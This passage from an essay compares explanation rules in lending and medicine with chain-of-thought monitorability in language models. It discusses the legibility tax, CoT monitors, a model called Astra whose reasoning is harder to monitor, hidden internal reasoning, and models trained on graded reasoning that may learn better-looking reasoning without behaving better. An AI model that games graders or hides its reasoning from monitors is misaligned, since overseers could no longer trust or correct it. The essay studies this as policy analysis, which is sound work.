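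A software vendor and a hospital may want the same thing from a model but have different mixes of patients. If patients with the same recorded facts face the same risk everywhere, a flexible model will suit both, and they need no audit to settle their disagreement. A simple model that omits some of those facts may suit only the vendor. Ebrahim's sepsis data suggest that this condition can fail in practice, since both readable and opaque models misjudged the risk in a new population.

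### Readability in language models

Research on readable AI that bears on such rules mostly concerns a model's answer, which a person might want to check, and its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers then rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model trained to spot mistakes. People could judge these solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. The new model was more accurate than the original but less accurate than the one rewarded only for correctness, and the researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax.

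*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to find the right answer and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. The rewritten solution closely resembles a post-hoc explanation of a credit decision. But someone checking a mathematical solution can follow each line and see whether the answer is right, however the first model found it, while a refused applicant can't check a refusal that way.

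OpenAI also uses models to monitor other models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors did far better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Much of this tax is the cost of computing rather than lost performance, so a developer could choose to pay it, as a lender can pay analysts to improve a scorecard. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

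Better models don't always write less readable reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then solved the problem. Across 12 openly available models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weak models less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports a weak and inconsistent relationship between ability and monitorability in small models.

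Developers may also be able to reduce the legibility tax. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to three test models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to their answers. The training strengthened the link between reasoning and answers, and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. If the method works on the largest models, it could do for them what the GA2M did for clinical prediction.

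So far, the largest models have moved away from legibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to reveal incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appeared at most lengths of output, so shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI based its conclusions largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal".

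### Which features apply to AI?

| | Consumer credit | Medicine | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance lost | One or two AUC points on large US samples | About zero on many patient records, very large on images | Not settled for readable reasoning |
| Can results expose a false explanation? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Main reader | Refused applicant | Clinician | Another model |
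| Who has to comply | Every lender for notices, only banks for model guidance | Makers of regulated devices | No developer has to report monitorability |
| Legal basis | Statute, regulation and guidance | Statute, with guidance on its meaning | Developers' own policies |
| Role of readability | Law requires reasons | Can earn an exemption | Developers' choice |

The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is small in credit scoring partly because chance limits how well any model can predict whether someone will repay. Chance matters much less to whether a computer program runs or a proof is valid, so there is no similar reason to expect the gap to stay small for language models. A rule that allowed only fully readable models would exclude language models, along with the software that analyzes chest X-rays.

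A rule about readable reasoning would impose a smaller burden, but that burden could grow. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), some experimental models do part of their reasoning in internal calculations that never become text, which limits what a monitor can see even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a design of this general kind, and that safety experts feared other companies would copy it and go further. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the report.

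A language model's explanations are in some respects easier to check than a lender's. Loan results can show that a lender's predictions were right on average, but not that "length of residence" was the real reason for a refusal. In one type of test, OpenAI changes something in a task and checks whether a monitor can identify from the model's reasoning why its behaviour changed. FinRegLab tested the fidelity of explanation tools in a similar way. OpenAI has published data and code from its tests so that other developers can report their own results.

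*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a narrower measure, which scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step the answer needed. It leaves whether the model actually reasoned that way to separate tests. A model could score well on both and still mislead its reader, just as a clear letter from a lender can give the wrong reason.

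Training can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI accidentally let automated graders that helped set the reward see the reasoning in some training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence on whether this had made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A lender using a points table doesn't have this problem, because rewarding staff for clear letters doesn't change the table.

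Busy clinicians rarely opened the model cards that developers wrote for them, but the reader of a language model's reasoning is usually another model, which can read every line. That model still has to be capable enough to follow the reasoning. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training worked with checkers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the main model's computing power. It failed when the checker was a ten-thousandth of the main model's size or as large as the main model, though the researchers couldn't rule out poor settings. Roytburg and colleagues found that weak models judged mathematical solutions better when the reasoning was more helpful, but that this advantage disappeared on graduate-level science questions once they controlled for length. The weak models probably lacked the facts they needed, which no rule about the form of the reasoning would fix.

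Competition matters more in AI than it did for adverse-action notices, because the notice rule covers every US lender. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that each developer may hesitate to take on the burden of monitorability unless assured that its rivals will too. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned OpenAI's chief scientist that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A US standard would still leave out foreign developers, much as the bank supervisors' guidance left out finance companies.

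Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, covering access to the reasoning, how easy it is to read, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much the reasoning helps those monitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported some of these, but none has reported all five. Publication alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew considerable criticism and the company released the model anyway.

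The legal form of a rule affects how long it lasts. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which Congress added in 1976, still applies, while the CFPB withdrew its guidance on opaque models after three years. Binding regulations can also be short-lived. ONC's model card requirements will have lasted about two years when they end in December 2026. The OCC's AI framework for banks, which creates no requirements, would be even easier to reverse. The developers' current disclosures depend only on their own policies.

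An exemption like the one in the Cures Act would limit the cost more predictably than a requirement, because a developer that found readability too expensive could choose review instead. A government could, for example, excuse AI developers from some testing if independent evaluators confirmed that their models' reasoning was monitorable. But the exemption would give developers an incentive only if the testing were otherwise compulsory. It would also need outside checks, because developers of exempt medical software decide for themselves whether they qualify.

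### Could a modest cost last for decades?

On an optimistic reading, the two cases suggest that society has long accepted slightly worse predictions in exchange for decisions that people can question. Lenders kept using scorecards for decades after more accurate methods became available, while obeying a law that made them give reasons. Mortgage lenders used the same FICO score for almost 30 years. Researchers chose a less accurate pneumonia model because they could check it. AI developers already accept some similar trade-offs. OpenAI monitors all external uses of Astra in which the model operates tools, and reports that this takes significant computing power.

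That inference is weak at its first step, because the notice rule never required scorecards, and lenders were using them before the rule existed. For much of the time that lenders used scorecards, they may have lost very little accuracy by doing so. Once opaque models became valuable enough, some large lenders adopted them and kept sending the required notices. Mortgage lenders did all have to use one score, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac imposed that requirement, and the score's formula was secret.

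The record therefore supports only the claim that firms will tolerate a small burden for a long time if avoiding it is troublesome or none of their rivals can avoid it. It doesn't show how firms behave when the burden is large or growing, which is what worries people about language models. OpenAI pays for the computing used in monitoring, but that doesn't commit it to building models whose reasoning monitors can follow.

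### Would developers offer thin explanations?

The pessimistic reading is that companies with a duty to explain will give whatever explanation is easiest to produce. Auto lenders chose the reasons in their letters by a process they hadn't validated, Earnest's employees picked reasons from an incomplete menu, and many developers of imaging software added heat maps that rarely helped clinicians notice mistakes.

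AI developers could do the same. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave models such as GPT-5 out of their study because the developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. If a law required developers only to "show the model's reasoning", a polished summary might satisfy it. Davies and Bearman ask for qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, partly because nobody can verify the other indicators without it.

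US notices contain little detail largely because the law requires little. Firms sometimes do more than the minimum, as SCHUFA did when it introduced a score that consumers can recompute. Blattner and colleagues' results show that a summary can be useful to a regulator that chooses its contents and can enforce the result. Examiners also made the auto lenders validate their method, which suggests that better supervision could improve explanations without a ban on opaque models.

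The comparison with lenders' letters also overlooks that a lender's reasons are generated after the decision, whereas a model may need its chain of thought to reach the answer. When it does, a developer can't replace the text with something more flattering without making the model worse. This is a good reason to expect more from readable reasoning than from reason codes, but it applies only to tasks that the model can't do without writing its reasoning down. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the range of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded".
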